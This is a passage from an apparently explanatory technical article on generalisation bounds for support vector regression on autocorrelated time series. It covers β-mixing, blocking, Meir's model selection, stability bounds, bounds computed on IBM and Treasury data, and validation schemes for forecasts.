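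For Gaussian noise, getting below 13 per cent requires an ε of about 1.5 standard deviations. At the most precise setting, an ε of about 0.6 standard deviations, the theorem does not apply because it requires k to be less than n/2.

### Compression without support vectors

Compression bounds exist for real-valued predictions. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) restates one by Bazinet and colleagues that holds for any bounded loss. The harder problem is finding a compression scheme that keeps few points when the targets are noisy.

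Hanneke, Kontorovich and Sadigurschi (2018) proved in *Agnostic Sample Compression for Linear Regression* that d + 1 data points are enough to determine a linear function of d inputs with the lowest total absolute error. With one input, some line with the lowest error passes through two of the data points, which determine it. With five lags as inputs, six points are enough. For 10,000 independent points and a loss capped at 1, the compression bound is then only about 0.05 above the average loss on the other points.

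With ε = 0 and a very large C, linear SVR approaches unpenalised absolute-error regression, and its solution is typically not sparse. Such a predictor can have thousands of support vectors and still be recoverable from six points, so having many support vectors is not evidence that a function is complicated.

For squared loss, by contrast, Hanneke, Kontorovich and Sadigurschi show that no scheme of fixed size can always match the lowest training error, even when the function is just a constant. The best constant is the mean of the targets, which can take n + 1 values when there are n targets, each 0 or 1. As n grows, a fixed number of stored points and bits cannot distinguish that many values.

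Schemes that tolerate a small inaccuracy avoid this obstacle. Hanneke, Kontorovich and Sadigurschi (2018), in *Sample Compression for Real-Valued Learners*, built one for noise-free targets by combining many functions, each trained on a small subset. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2026), in *An Agnostic Sample Compression Scheme for Squared Loss of Near-Linear Size*, extended the idea to noisy targets. Their predictor comes within α of the lowest average squared loss in the class, and its size is at most a constant times D ln³(2/α), where D is the fat-shattering dimension at a scale of at most α/128. This result proves that such a scheme exists, but it does not concern SVR's support vectors. It is also far from practical use, since the usual upper bound on D is over 160 million for functions with norm at most 10 and α = 0.1.

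### Sharp bounds for wide margins

For classifiers, the theory has become much more exact. Hanneke and Kontorovich proved that a support vector machine that separates its training data with margin γ has a risk of at most a constant times

r²/(γ²n) + ln(1/η)/n,

where r is the length of the longest input vector and γ is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest point. No learning method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They also proved the same bound for the Perceptron, an algorithm from the 1950s that adjusts its hyperplane after each mistake, so the guarantee is not peculiar to support vector machines.

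Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, dealt with classifiers that leave some training points within the margin or on the wrong side. If L is the fraction of such points, the main part of their limit on the gap is a constant times

√[L ln(e/L)/(γ²n)] + ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n).

This bound matches a known lower bound for every combination of L, γ and n. Its second term has a logarithm that Hanneke and Kontorovich's result lacks, because this bound covers every hyperplane with the given margin, not only the one a support vector machine picks.

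Neither margin bound applies to SVR, because both concern points on the wrong side of a hyperplane, whereas SVR measures error as a distance. The bounds could apply to forecasts of whether a price will rise or fall if the observations were independent, but even then they may be uninformative. A Gaussian kernel can separate any distinct lag vectors, but if these are far apart compared with the kernel's width, the widest margin is about 1/√n. The term r²/(γ²n) is then about 1, however many observations there are.

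### Burges's digits

Burges tested whether such bounds help to choose a kernel. The experiment varied the width of a Gaussian kernel on images of handwritten digits, with 10,000 for training and 60,000 for testing. For each width, Burges calculated the leave-one-out bound from the number of support vectors and, for comparison, the classical VC bound, using D²/M² + 1 as the margin-based estimate of the VC dimension.

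The VC-type bound was about 100 times the measured test error, but both were lowest at about the same kernel width. For the digits 2 to 9, the σ² that minimised the bound was within a factor of two of the best value and always below it. The digit 1 gave no clear result. The leave-one-out bound was closer to the test error throughout, but it had no minimum in the range tested, so it could not be used to choose a width. Burges called it elegant but wrote, "I have yet to find a use for this bound". He noted that the error often seems to rise while the number of support vectors falls.

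This is a single set of experiments on classification, and the VC-type figure relied on an argument that Burges did not consider rigorous for support vector machines. The experiments do show that a bound's tightness is separate from how well it ranks the candidates, and the support vector count ranked them less well than the VC-type figure did.

### Where the order of the data matters

The deletion step uses no probability, so it also holds for a time series. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, recommend keeping such deterministic results separate from the statistical assumptions added to them. The proof of the leave-one-out bound needs such an assumption to go from deleted points to new ones.

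Let Lᵢ be the loss on pair i after training on all the others. Only Lₙ resembles a forecast, because only then do all the training pairs come before the pair being predicted. The proof replaces the expected value of Lₙ with the expected average of all n losses, which requires every Lᵢ to have the same expected value. This is true if the pairs are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent pairs from one distribution are exchangeable, but this step doesn't require independence.

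Pairs built from lag vectors are not exchangeable, because the target of each pair is the last input of the next one. If their order did not matter, the target of every pair would have to equal the last input of every other pair, which is possible only if the series is constant. Deleting a pair also does not remove its target from the training data. In the series 3, 5, 4, 6, 8, 7 with two lags, for example, the pair with target 6 is followed by two pairs that have 6 as an input.

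Even without the overlap, the observations in most autocorrelated series would not be exchangeable. Exchangeable observations are all equally correlated, but values in most series resemble their neighbours more than distant values. Deleting a pair from the middle leaves its neighbours on both sides in the training data, so most of the Lᵢ measure how well SVR fills gaps, as in the random splits of Gupta and colleagues.

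Exchangeability is not enough for the compression bounds, because their proofs treat the points not selected as support vectors as an independent test set. With five lags, each window of six values shares at least one value with each of the five windows before it and the five after it. If every eleventh window is a support vector, every window in between overlaps with a support vector, so none of them can serve as an independent test.

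## Autocorrelated but stationary series

The bounds based on VC dimension and on norms assume independent pairs, but their proofs can be extended to a long series whose distant past has little influence on its future, because such a series contains many nearly independent stretches. Whether premise 4 holds then depends on how fast the influence of the past fades and how many observations are lost in the extension. The series is assumed to be stationary, so the risk R(f) is the same at every date.

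### Measuring how fast the past fades

The usual measure is the β-mixing coefficient. If B stands for any event that concerns the series a or more steps after time t, then

β_a = E[ sup_B |P(B | all values up to t) − P(B)| ].

The supremum is the largest change in the probability of any future event once the past is known, and the expectation averages this change over possible pasts. The coefficient β_a is 0 if everything a or more steps ahead is independent of the past, and it cannot exceed 1. A series is β-mixing if β_a tends to zero as a grows. Theorems usually assume either exponential mixing, where β_a shrinks like, say, 0.9^a, or the slower algebraic mixing, where it shrinks like a power of 1/a.

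For the autoregression in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh Gaussian noise, β_a is about 0.9^a/π for large a. McDonald and colleagues list other common β-mixing models, including ARMA models (which combine past values with past noise), GARCH models (in which the size of the noise depends on the past) and certain Markov processes. Meir (2000) reports in *Nonparametric Time Series Prediction Through Adaptive Model Selection* that ARMA models mix exponentially fast if they are stable and their noise has a probability density.

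Without the density condition, a series may fail to be mixing even if its autocorrelation fades quickly. Suppose each value is half the previous one plus either 0 or ½, depending on a coin toss. This series is stationary, and its autocorrelation at k steps is 0.5^k. But the binary digits of each value record all the earlier coin tosses, so the value a hundred steps ahead still determines today's exactly. Hence β_a equals 1 for every a. A forecaster who has checked only the autocorrelations has therefore not checked the mixing assumption that the bounds need.

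### Cutting the series into blocks

The standard fix uses an idea Bernstein introduced in 1927, which Yu developed for this purpose in 1994. It divides the n pairs into 2μ consecutive blocks of length a, so that n = 2μa, and numbers the blocks in order. The proof has three steps.

1. The training error is the average of the errors on the odd-numbered and the even-numbered blocks. If it differs from the risk by more than ε for some function, the error on at least one of these halves does so too. Both halves have the same distribution because the series is stationary, so it is enough to study the odd-numbered blocks and double the probability of failure.

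2. A gap of length a separates each odd-numbered block from the next. Replacing one of these blocks with an independent copy changes the probability of any event by at most β_a, so replacing all of them changes it by at most μβ_a.

3. The μ blocks are now independent of one another, and the theory for independent data applies to them.

The result is

P(worst gap > ε) ≤ 2 P(worst gap over μ independent blocks > ε) + 2μβ_a.

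The number of blocks μ is the effective sample size, and the term 2μβ_a accounts for the error from treating the blocks as independent. With lag vectors, the windows at the edge of a block reach d values into the gap, so β_a becomes β_{a−d}. Blocking thus handles both the overlap of neighbouring windows and the dependence in the series itself.

Suppose that β_a = 0.9^a and n = 10,000. Blocks of length 100 give μ = 50, so the effective sample size in the bound is 50 rather than 10,000. The extra failure probability is 100 × 0.9^100, or about 0.3 per cent, and rises to about 0.4 per cent with five lags. Blocks of length 50 would double μ to 100, but the extra term would exceed 1 and the bound would give no guarantee.

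This is very cautious. For a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.9, the usual formula for the variance of the sample mean gives an effective size of

n(1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9) ≈ 526,

about ten times as many. Part of the difference arises because the proof bounds the error of each half separately. Most of it arises because the average of 100 such values is as precise as the average of nearly six independent ones, while the proof counts the block as a single observation. The two figures also answer different questions. The 526 applies to one average, whereas the bound has to cover the worst function in a class.

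In the earlier example of predicting rises and falls with 1, 9 or 49 lags, the bounds with 1,000 independent pairs were 0.44, 0.38 and 0.54, and SRM chose nine lags. With an effective sample size of 100 and the same training errors, the bounds are about 0.70, 0.79 and 1.16. SRM now chooses the single lag, with h = 2, and all three bounds are worse than the 0.5 of a coin toss. The doubled failure probability would add less than 0.01 to each bound. A full proof would add more, because the average loss over a block can take values between 0 and 1, which complicates the count of patterns. If β_a = 0.9^a, a forecaster would need about 30,000 observations to get an effective sample size of 100. The blocks have to be about 150 observations long because windows with 49 lags take up a third of each gap.

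The effective sample size recovers as the series grows, because under exponential mixing the blocks need to be only slightly longer. With a million observations, blocks of 150 give μ = 3,333 and an extra failure probability below 0.1 per cent, so a hundred times as much data has increased μ by a factor of 67. Under algebraic mixing the blocks must lengthen much faster, so the effective sample size recovers more slowly.

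### Structural risk minimisation for series

Blocking made it possible to extend SRM itself to time series. Meir's *Structural Risk Minimization for Nonparametric Time Series Prediction*, from 1997, did this for squared error, and the longer paper of 2000 did it for the p-th power of the absolute error. Both papers arrange the functions by two indices, the number of lags d and a complexity index k, such as the number of hidden units in a neural network. Let f̂ be the function in class F_{d,k} with the lowest training error. Its risk splits into

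R(f̂) = [R(f̂) − R*_{d,k}] + [R*_{d,k} − R*_d] + R*_d,

where R*_{d,k} is the lowest risk in the class and R*_d is the lowest risk that any function of d lags can achieve.

The first bracket is the estimation error, which comes from having limited data. The second is the approximation error, which comes from restricting the form of the function. R*_d contains the unavoidable noise and the error from ignoring values more than d steps back. Adding lags can only lower R*_d, but it makes the other two errors harder to keep small. Choosing the number of lags is therefore part of the problem, whereas ordinary regression takes the inputs as given.

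Meir's criterion therefore adds two penalties to the training error:

R̂(f) + √[A(ln N_{d,k} + c_k)/μ] + √[A c′_d/μ].

N_{d,k} is the covering number of the class, the number of functions needed so that every member of the class is close to one of them. If the series stays between −B and B, then A = 32(2B)^{2p}. The constants c_k = 2 ln k + 1 and c′_d = 2 ln d + 1 divide the permitted failure probability among the classes, as in ordinary SRM. The forecaster minimises the criterion over functions, complexities and lags together.

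For the function that this procedure selects, the theorem of 2000 states that

E[R] ≤ min over d, k of { R*_{d,k} + c₁√[(½γ ln μ + ln K + c_k)/μ] + c₂/√μ } + 4(2B)^p μβ_{a/2}.

Here γ is the pseudo-dimension of the class and K comes from a bound on its covering number. The theorem requires a stationary, bounded, β-mixing series, bounded functions with finite pseudo-dimension, and blocks at least twice as long as the lag vector. It is an oracle inequality like the one for independent data, but it covers the choice of both lags and complexity.

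The constants are too large for the bound to be useful in practice. If the series lies between −½ and ½, no loss can exceed 1. With μ = 50, the lag penalty alone is then 0.8 for one lag and 1.2 for two. In the theorem, c₂ is at least 950, so c₂/√μ falls below 1 only when μ exceeds 900,000. With β_a = 0.9^a, that would take several hundred million observations. Meir was interested in how fast the error shrinks, and dependence slows this down. Under exponential mixing at a rate like 0.9^a, the paper's choice of μ grows as √n. The estimation error then shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for independent data, so halving it takes 16 times as many observations instead of four.

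Both papers acknowledge that they have no useful upper bound on the error added by finite memory. That would require knowing how fast the best forecast from d lags approaches the best forecast from the whole past, and nobody knew this rate for general mixing series. One can calculate it for a specific model. Suppose that each value is the current noise plus 0.9 times the previous noise, with noise of variance 1. The best linear forecast has a mean squared error of 1.36 with one lag, 1.07 with five and 1.02 with ten, and the error approaches 1 as the number of lags grows. Without a model, a forecaster cannot tell how much another lag would reduce the error. The bound on the risk of the selected function still holds, but it does not show how far that function is from the best possible forecast.

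A more serious difficulty is that the penalties contain μ, which depends on the mixing rate. Meir assumes this rate is known, but finds no practical way to establish it outside special cases such as Gaussian or Markov series, and calls mixing properties "more of a theoretician's dream than a practical tool". McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish later proposed an estimator for the mixing coefficients, but McDonald and Shalizi (2017) note in *Rademacher Complexity of Stationary Sequences* that nobody had derived bounds that account for the error in such estimates.

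Alquier and Wintenberger (2012), in *Model selection for weakly dependent time series forecasting*, avoid the problem by choosing the model and the number of lags without using any dependence coefficient. Within each class, their method draws a function at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially as the training error rises. It then compares the classes by a penalised criterion. The risk of the result exceeds the lowest risk in the best class by at most a constant times

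√(D/n) (ln n)^(5/2),

plus a smaller term, where D measures the complexity of the class. Apart from the logarithm, this is the rate for independent data. The theorem covers stable ARMA models whose noise rarely takes extreme values, and also the coin-toss series above, which is not mixing at all. At n = 10,000, however, the logarithmic factor is about 257, and the constant still depends on how strongly the series depends on its past. A forecaster can therefore run the procedure without knowing the dependence, but cannot calculate the guarantee.

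### Bounds that cover support vector regression

Meir's theorem concerns time series forecasting, but it does not directly justify SVR because it assumes a finite pseudo-dimension, which the norm balls of a Gaussian kernel do not have. Meir's examples are neural networks, radial basis functions and splines. In a remark, he suggests that a scale-sensitive measure such as the fat-shattering dimension could replace the pseudo-dimension, though this would require a more careful analysis.

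Rademacher complexity covers norm balls more easily. McDonald and Shalizi summarise a 2009 bound by Mohri and Rostamizadeh for stationary β-mixing series and functions of a fixed number of lags, in which μ replaces n in both the complexity and the confidence term. For functions with norm at most 10 and a Gaussian kernel, the capacity term 2Λκ/√n was 0.20 with 10,000 independent pairs. With μ = 50 it becomes 2.8. If β_a = 0.9^a, a forecaster would need blocks of about 140 observations and a series of about 2.8 million to bring it back to 0.20.

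In an earlier paper, *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes*, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008) apply the idea of stability to SVR itself. They note that SVR had already been used on time series with some success but, to their knowledge, without any theory to support this use. They also object that earlier work, including Meir's, defined risk as the error on a test point independent of the training sample, whereas a forecaster usually predicts the value that comes right after the sample and depends on it.

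Stability bounds this discrepancy. Dropping the last b training pairs changes the fitted function only a little and leaves the next value b steps away from the remaining data. In expectation, the risk in the forecasting problem therefore differs from the risk on an independent test point by at most b times the stability coefficient plus Mβ_b, where M is the largest possible loss. With targets between 0 and 1, κ = 1, n = 10,000, a penalty weight of λ = 0.1 and β_b = 0.9^b, this bound is smallest when b is about 58, where it is about 0.07.

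Their main bound uses the same trick of removing neighbours. Removing b pairs on either side of a training pair makes that pair nearly independent of the rest, and each removal changes the loss by at most the stability coefficient. The theorem for SVR assumes a stationary series, bounded targets, a bounded kernel and algebraic φ-mixing, meaning φ(k) = φ₀/kʳ with r > 1. The coefficient φ(k) is defined like β_k, but with the worst case over all pasts instead of the average.

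That requirement is much stronger, and the Gaussian autoregression with coefficient 0.9 does not meet it. For any k, a sufficiently extreme value will leave the series far from its usual range k steps later, so φ(k) = 1 for every k. A bounded series, which the theorem requires anyway, can meet it more easily.

Even under this assumption the bound is loose. For the values above and 95 per cent confidence, Bousquet and Elisseeff's formula for independent pairs added 0.28 to the training error, whereas Mohri and Rostamizadeh's adds about 85 if φ(k) = 1/k². For the bound to be informative, they require λ to stay well above n^(1/r − 1/2) as n grows. For r = 4 and n = 10,000 this threshold is 0.1, or C = 0.0005, far below the common default of 1. They also prove a bound for stable algorithms on β-mixing series. It assumes less about the series but has an additional term for the mixing coefficient.

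### Consistency and learning rates

A forecaster may settle for the weaker guarantee that SVR's risk approaches the lowest attainable risk as the series grows. In *Learning from dependent observations*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2007) show that SVR is consistent in this sense for some sequence of penalty weights λₙ that shrinks to zero. Their result requires only that long-run averages over the observed pairs converge to fixed values, that the targets have a finite mean absolute value, and that the kernel is rich enough to approximate any reasonable function, as the Gaussian kernel is. The series need not be mixing or stationary, and its noise need not be bounded.

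Forecasting a chaotic system fits this framework. Its state follows a fixed, deterministic rule, so it never becomes independent of its past in the usual sense. Steinwart and colleagues prove that if the system is ergodic, meaning that its averages over time converge to its expected values, the averages still converge when independent measurement noise is added. A suitable sequence λₙ therefore exists for noisy observations of the system.

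The theorem's weakness is that the sequence it guarantees depends on the process, which the forecaster doesn't know. Steinwart and colleagues cite Nobel's result that no learning method is consistent, under squared loss, for all stationary ergodic processes with values between 0 and 1. This rules out any general remedy, including choosing λ by validation, because validation would be part of the learning method.

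For independent pairs, λn had to grow without limit. Blocking replaces n with μ, so λμ has to grow without limit instead, and how fast λ may shrink depends on how fast the process mixes. Under exponential mixing, μ can grow almost as fast as n, so λ may shrink almost as fast as 1/n. If β_a falls only as 1/a, the blocks have to be longer than √n, which keeps μ below √n, and the argument allows λ to shrink only more slowly than 1/√n. A sequence of λ values that works under exponential mixing may therefore fail under this slower mixing.

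Consistency with a sequence λₙ chosen in advance therefore requires some limit on the dependence. Steinwart and colleagues prove it under α-mixing, a weaker condition than β-mixing, if the coefficients fall at least as fast as some power of 1/a. Their regression result allows unbounded noise and non-stationary series. *On the Consistency of Kernel Methods with Dependent Observations* (2024) requires only that the empirical distribution of the data converge, to a limit that may itself be random. The drawback is again that no single sequence λₙ works for every limit, and any finite-sample result would have to assume a minimum speed of convergence.

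Later work that assumes mixing has come close to the learning rates for independent data. According to McDonald and colleagues, an oracle inequality by Steinwart and Christmann for α-mixing observations gives rates close to the best ones for independent observations. Roy and Saminger-Platz (2025), in *Online Regularized Learning Algorithms in RKHS with β- and φ-Mixing Sequences*, credit Sun and Wu with matching those best rates up to a logarithmic factor for regularised least squares. In 2019, Blanchard and Zadorozhnyi derived rates for kernel ridge regression under a related condition, C-mixing, using a method that *Learning Ergodic Dynamical Systems from a Finite Trajectory* (2026) describes as close to its own.

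Roy and Saminger-Platz study a kernel method that updates its function after each observation, using squared loss and the norm penalty. They assume a stationary Markov chain with bounded targets. The t-th update has a step size proportional to 1/t^θ, and for θ between ½ and 1 the distance from the penalised solution shrinks as t^(−θ/2), exactly as with independent data. At θ = 1, dependence slows the rate from t^(−α) to t^(−α/2), where α = λ/(λ + κ²), so reaching a given accuracy takes roughly the square of the number of observations needed with independent data.

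Similar guarantees exist outside kernel methods. Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, prove one for deep neural networks trained by gradient descent on exponentially β-mixing data. If the target function has d inputs and, roughly speaking, p derivatives, the expected squared distance between the estimate and the function shrinks as n^(−2p/(2p+d)), apart from an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. This is the best possible rate for independent data. Their test point is independent of the training sample, so the result has the limitation that Mohri and Rostamizadeh criticised.

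### When dependence costs almost nothing

The near-independent rates suggest that blocking overstates how much dependence reduces the effective sample size, and the first-order autoregression shows why. If a forecaster estimates its coefficient of 0.9 by least squares, the variance of the estimate in large samples is (1 − 0.9²)/n, which gives a standard error of 0.0044 for 10,000 observations. Ten thousand independent pairs with the same joint distribution would give the same standard error, so the effective sample size for this task is the full 10,000, compared with 526 for estimating the mean and 50 in the blocking bound.

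If the coefficient is 0.99, the influence of the past fades about ten times more slowly, so blocking needs far longer blocks. Yet the standard error falls to 0.0014, because the series varies more widely relative to the noise, which makes the coefficient easier to estimate precisely.

Dependence does no harm here because each target contains new noise that is unpredictable from the past. The inputs are autocorrelated, but the errors around the true function are not, so they cancel as quickly as independent errors would. If a forecaster instead fits a constant to the same series, the errors have all the autocorrelation of the series, and the effective sample size drops back to 526.

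*Physics-informed learning under mixing* (2025) describes the reduced effective sample size as a cause of needlessly slow rates. It builds on a 2022 analysis by Ziemann and Tu and derives bounds for regularised regression that hold in expectation and with high probability.

The reasoning behind the autoregression example can extend to SVR if the noise is symmetric and the class contains the true function and includes enough lags. The slope of SVR's loss at each error is then unpredictable from the past. But Vapnik's theory was attractive because its bounds hold without assuming that the class is right. When the class is wrong, the errors are generally autocorrelated, as they are for the constant forecast, and the effective sample size can shrink again.

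### Ergodic series without a mixing rate

The weakest assumption in this literature is that the series is stationary and ergodic. McDonald and colleagues report Adams and Nobel's result that a finite VC dimension is then enough for consistency within the class, meaning that the largest gap between training error and risk still tends to zero. This does not contradict Nobel's negative theorem, which concerns approaching the lowest risk of any function, not just those in the class. But Adams and Nobel's result gives no rate of convergence, and no rate can hold for every ergodic series.

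A rule's training error can be far from its long-run error rate even when the series is stationary. Suppose a series has two states, up and down, and at each step stays in its current state with probability 0.999999 and switches otherwise. This series is stationary and ergodic, and over many millions of steps it spends about half its time in each state, but a sample of 100 values will almost certainly contain only one state. If that state is up, the rule "always predict up" has a training error of 0 and a long-run error rate of 0.5. The same problem occurs with any larger sample if switches are rare enough.

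This series is also a counterexample to a theorem that would otherwise support premise 4. McDonald and Shalizi state that for stationary series the expected worst gap is at most the ordinary Rademacher complexity, with no mixing condition. For the two rules "always up" and "always down", the complexity as they define it is about 0.08 at n = 100, but the expected worst gap is about 0.5. Their proof compares each observation with an alternative drawn conditional on the same past. In this series the alternative is almost always the same state again, so its expected loss given that past differs from the long-run risk.

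## Bounds computed on real series, and validation as the alternative

A valid bound can guide a choice only if it is small enough to separate good forecasts from bad ones (premise 5). McDonald and colleagues tested this by computing bounds for share price volatility and the American economy. They used blocking, which treats n dependent observations as μ independent ones.

### Fifty years of IBM returns

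The longer series consists of 12,541 daily returns on IBM shares from January 1962 to October 2011. The target was the logarithm of the squared return, a measure of volatility, so they removed the 688 days when the price did not change. They compared a stochastic volatility model, in which volatility is a hidden quantity that drifts from day to day, with a two-lag autoregression and with the mean of the series. The loss was the absolute error.

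| Forecast | μ | Training error | 95% bound on risk | AIC relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic volatility | 538 | 1.44 | 15.92 | −2,816 |
| Two-lag autoregression | 538 | 1.49 | 15.00 | −348 |
| Mean | 658 | 1.51 | 12.63 | 0 |

SRM picks the mean, which has the lowest bound. AIC, for which lower is also better, strongly favours the volatility model.

On this logarithmic scale, an error of 1.44 means misjudging the size of a day's return by a factor of about two, and an error of 15.92 by a factor of about 2,900. The bounds are also weaker than the limit implied by one of their own assumptions. To handle an unbounded loss, the calculation assumes that the root mean squared loss of the forecasts is at most 2.22. An average loss cannot exceed the root mean square, so this assumption alone limits the risk to 2.22, without any data.

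McDonald and colleagues conclude that the volatility model's 5 per cent improvement on the mean may be spurious and that the model is probably overfitting. The bounds do not support this. The volatility model's upper limit of 15.92 is compatible with a true risk equal to its training error of 1.44. The bound adds a penalty of 14.48 to the training error of the volatility model and 11.12 to that of the mean, so the volatility model would have had the higher bound even with no training error. Its actual advantage of 0.07 would decide the comparison only if the difference between the two penalties shrank by a factor of 48. If penalties fall as 1/√μ, that requires over 100,000 years of daily returns.

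### Estimating the mixing coefficients

These bounds also depend on how quickly the influence of past values fades. McDonald and colleagues estimated the mixing coefficient at 0.017 for a gap of eight days. For longer gaps they estimated it as zero and used that value, though they noted that it was presumably too low.

The bounds are sensitive to small errors in this estimate. With blocks of 11 days and two lags, the relevant gap is nine days, and blocking adds 2μβ₉ = 1,076β₉ to the probability that the bound fails. To keep this addition below 5 per cent, β₉ must be less than 0.00005, several hundred times smaller than the estimate for a gap one day shorter. The fitted volatility model suggests that β₉ is larger than this, because its log volatility has a correlation of 0.996 from one day to the next, and so of 0.96 after nine days. A larger β₉ would require longer blocks, which would reduce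 μ and raise all three bounds.

This difficulty is general. Mixing coefficients measure dependence between the whole past and the whole future, but from a single series one can estimate joint distributions only over short stretches. These can never show more dependence than the full past and future have, and no finite sample can rule out dependence over spans longer than its own. McDonald and colleagues' method estimates the coefficients from one series, but it works only if the series is β-mixing, "an assumption that cannot be verified".

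McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Generalization error bounds for stationary autoregressive models*, instead calculated the coefficients from a long autoregression with Gaussian noise. They fitted it to 12,150 daily changes in the ten-year US Treasury rate and obtained μ = 867. Using a Gaussian model brings back an assumption about the distribution of the data, which Vapnik's theory was meant to avoid.

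For the Treasury rate, AIC selected 36 lags and the bound selected one. The bound on the expected squared error was 0.0079, with the loss capped at 0.05. A forecast of no change would have had a loss that large on only three days in 48 years, so a limit of 0.0079 on the average has no practical use. The paper says AIC is clearly overfitting, but bases this on the bounds, not on forecasts of later rates.

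### A business-cycle model

Economic data are scarcer. McDonald and colleagues also fitted a standard business-cycle model to 245 quarterly observations of US output, consumption, investment and hours worked from 1948 to 2010. They estimated that these were equivalent to about 25 independent observations. The training error was 0.046 and the bound was 2.29. The bound is therefore about 50 times the training error, which is less than two orders of magnitude, although they describe the difference as three.

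The bound is still vacuous. The calculation assumes that the four series, measured as deviations from trend, have an expected combined size below 0.1, so a forecast of no deviation would have an expected loss below 0.1. McDonald and colleagues state that macroeconomic series are too short for nontrivial bounds.

### The same calculation for support vector regression

None of these models is SVR, whose capacity depends on its norm rather than the number of parameters. Its comparable capacity term is 2Λκ/√μ, where Λ is the upper limit on the norm and κ = 1 for a Gaussian kernel.

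| Effective sample size μ | Norm at most 2 | Norm at most 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 538 (IBM) | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 2.8 |
| 25 (business cycle) | 0.80 | 4.0 |

If a series has unit variance, forecasting its mean gives an expected absolute error of at most 1, or 0.80 if the values are Gaussian. The capacity term is 0.20 with 10,000 independent pairs, which is small enough that the bound can be useful. It rises to 2.8 when the effective sample size is 50, so the bound exceeds the error from forecasting the mean even if SVR has zero training error.

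A much flatter function does not solve the problem. With a norm of at most 2, forecasts stay within two standard deviations of the constant b, and the capacity term at μ = 50 is 0.57. With the loss capped at 3, the confidence term is 0.52, so the two terms total 1.09.

Some of this looseness may come from the proof. For bounded losses and exponential mixing, McDonald and colleagues consider how far the function with the lowest training error can fall short of the best in its class. In the worst case, the shortfall lies between constant multiples of √(h/n) and √(h ln n/√n). At n = 10,000 the two expressions differ by a factor of 30, so the theory does not establish how much dependence reduces accuracy.

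### Whether a loose bound can rank models

A bound can be far too high and still put candidates in the right order, because any amount it adds equally to every candidate cancels in the comparison. In the Treasury example, about 0.0075 of the 0.0079 is a confidence term that is the same for every number of lags. The ranking is reliable when the penalty rises from one candidate to the next by about as much as the true gap between risk and training error does. On the IBM data, the penalties differed by 3.36 when the training errors differed by 0.07, so the bound ranked the models by capacity alone.

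Burges's digit experiments gave a more favourable result. The bound was about 100 times the test error, but it was lowest near the best kernel width. Anguita, Ghio and colleagues (2012) found something similar in *Structural Risk Minimization and Rademacher Complexity for Regression*, using a version of SVR with a capped loss and ε = 0. They took 100 independent points from a wavy curve, added noise, and tried ten limits on the norm with ten kernel widths, estimating the Rademacher complexity for each combination by repeatedly fitting random signs. At the selected width, the norm limit with the lowest bound also had the lowest true error, although the bound was loose.

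This is one artificial example. The complexity estimates are also not strict upper limits, because fitting the random signs is a non-convex problem and an algorithm that stops at a local optimum can give too low an estimate.

Autocorrelation makes the bound less likely to rank functions well. Blocking multiplies the capacity term by √(n/μ), which is about 4.7 for the IBM data, but leaves the training errors unchanged. The bound will therefore favour functions that are too flat or have too few lags if dependence removes less information than blocking assumes, as in the autoregression, where least squares estimated the coefficient as precisely as it would have from independent pairs.

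Some forecasters have nevertheless used bounds to choose their models. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Time Series Prediction Based on Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machine*, used a VC bound to identify autoregressive models whose parameters change over time. They describe their two SVM-based models as feasible and effective. *An Efficient and Simplified Model for Forecasting using SRM* compares SVR with models selected by SRM on retail sales, and reports similar accuracy with less computation. It treats SRM as an alternative to SVR, whereas the standard claim is that SVR applies SRM. Neither paper shows that choosing a model with a bound works better than choosing one by testing on held-out data.

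### How forecasters choose the settings

Forecasters usually try many combinations of C, ε, kernel width and number of lags, and keep the one that best predicts data left out of the fitting. Five values of C, four of ε, five widths and four numbers of lags make 400 combinations. They must score the combinations with a measure that does not depend on ε, such as the absolute error, and should use the same dates for every number of lags.

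Some studies fix the number of lags beforehand with the method of false nearest neighbours. Two lag vectors may be close together only because they contain too few lags, in which case adding another lag separates them. The method adds lags until few such pairs remain.

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, compared ten ways to leave data out, including these five.

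| Scheme | Fit on | Test on |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout | the first 70% of the series | the last 30% |
| Repeated holdout | the 60% before a random date | the 10% after it, for ten dates |
| Rolling origin | all blocks up to a given one | the next block, moving forward through ten blocks |
| Blocked cross-validation | nine of ten consecutive blocks | the remaining block, each in turn |
| Ordinary cross-validation | nine of ten random parts | the remaining part, each in turn |

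Rolling-origin evaluation is also called prequential evaluation or time series cross-validation. In both rolling-origin and holdout evaluation, every test value comes after the training data. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports a still widespread belief that credible forecast evaluation requires this order.

Validating in time order uses the data less efficiently. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proves that if a scheme never trains on data later than the test data, the share of the series used in its smallest training set plus the share tested is at most 1. A forecaster who wants every fit to use at least 60 per cent of the series can therefore test on at most 40 per cent. Tenfold cross-validation fits on 90 per cent and tests on the whole series, but only because it trains on values that come after the test data.

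The harm from training on later data depends on how close those data are to the test point. Li shows that using them changes the expected loss at a test point by at most 2Mβ_δ, where M is a bound on the absolute loss and δ is the number of steps to the nearest later training observation. With M = 1 and β_δ = 0.9^δ, a gap of 50 steps limits the change to about 0.01. In blocked cross-validation, leaving such a gap on both sides of the test block removes at most 100 of 10,000 training observations, whereas the capacity bound, under the same mixing rate, reduced the effective sample size from 10,000 to 50.

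The gap between training and test data can also be too wide, because a forecaster usually predicts a value soon after the training data end. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (2024) analyses a case in which correlations last for about 100 steps. An error estimate for a test point unrelated to the training data overstated the error at a point five steps ahead. The gap should therefore match the forecast horizon.

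### When ordinary cross-validation works

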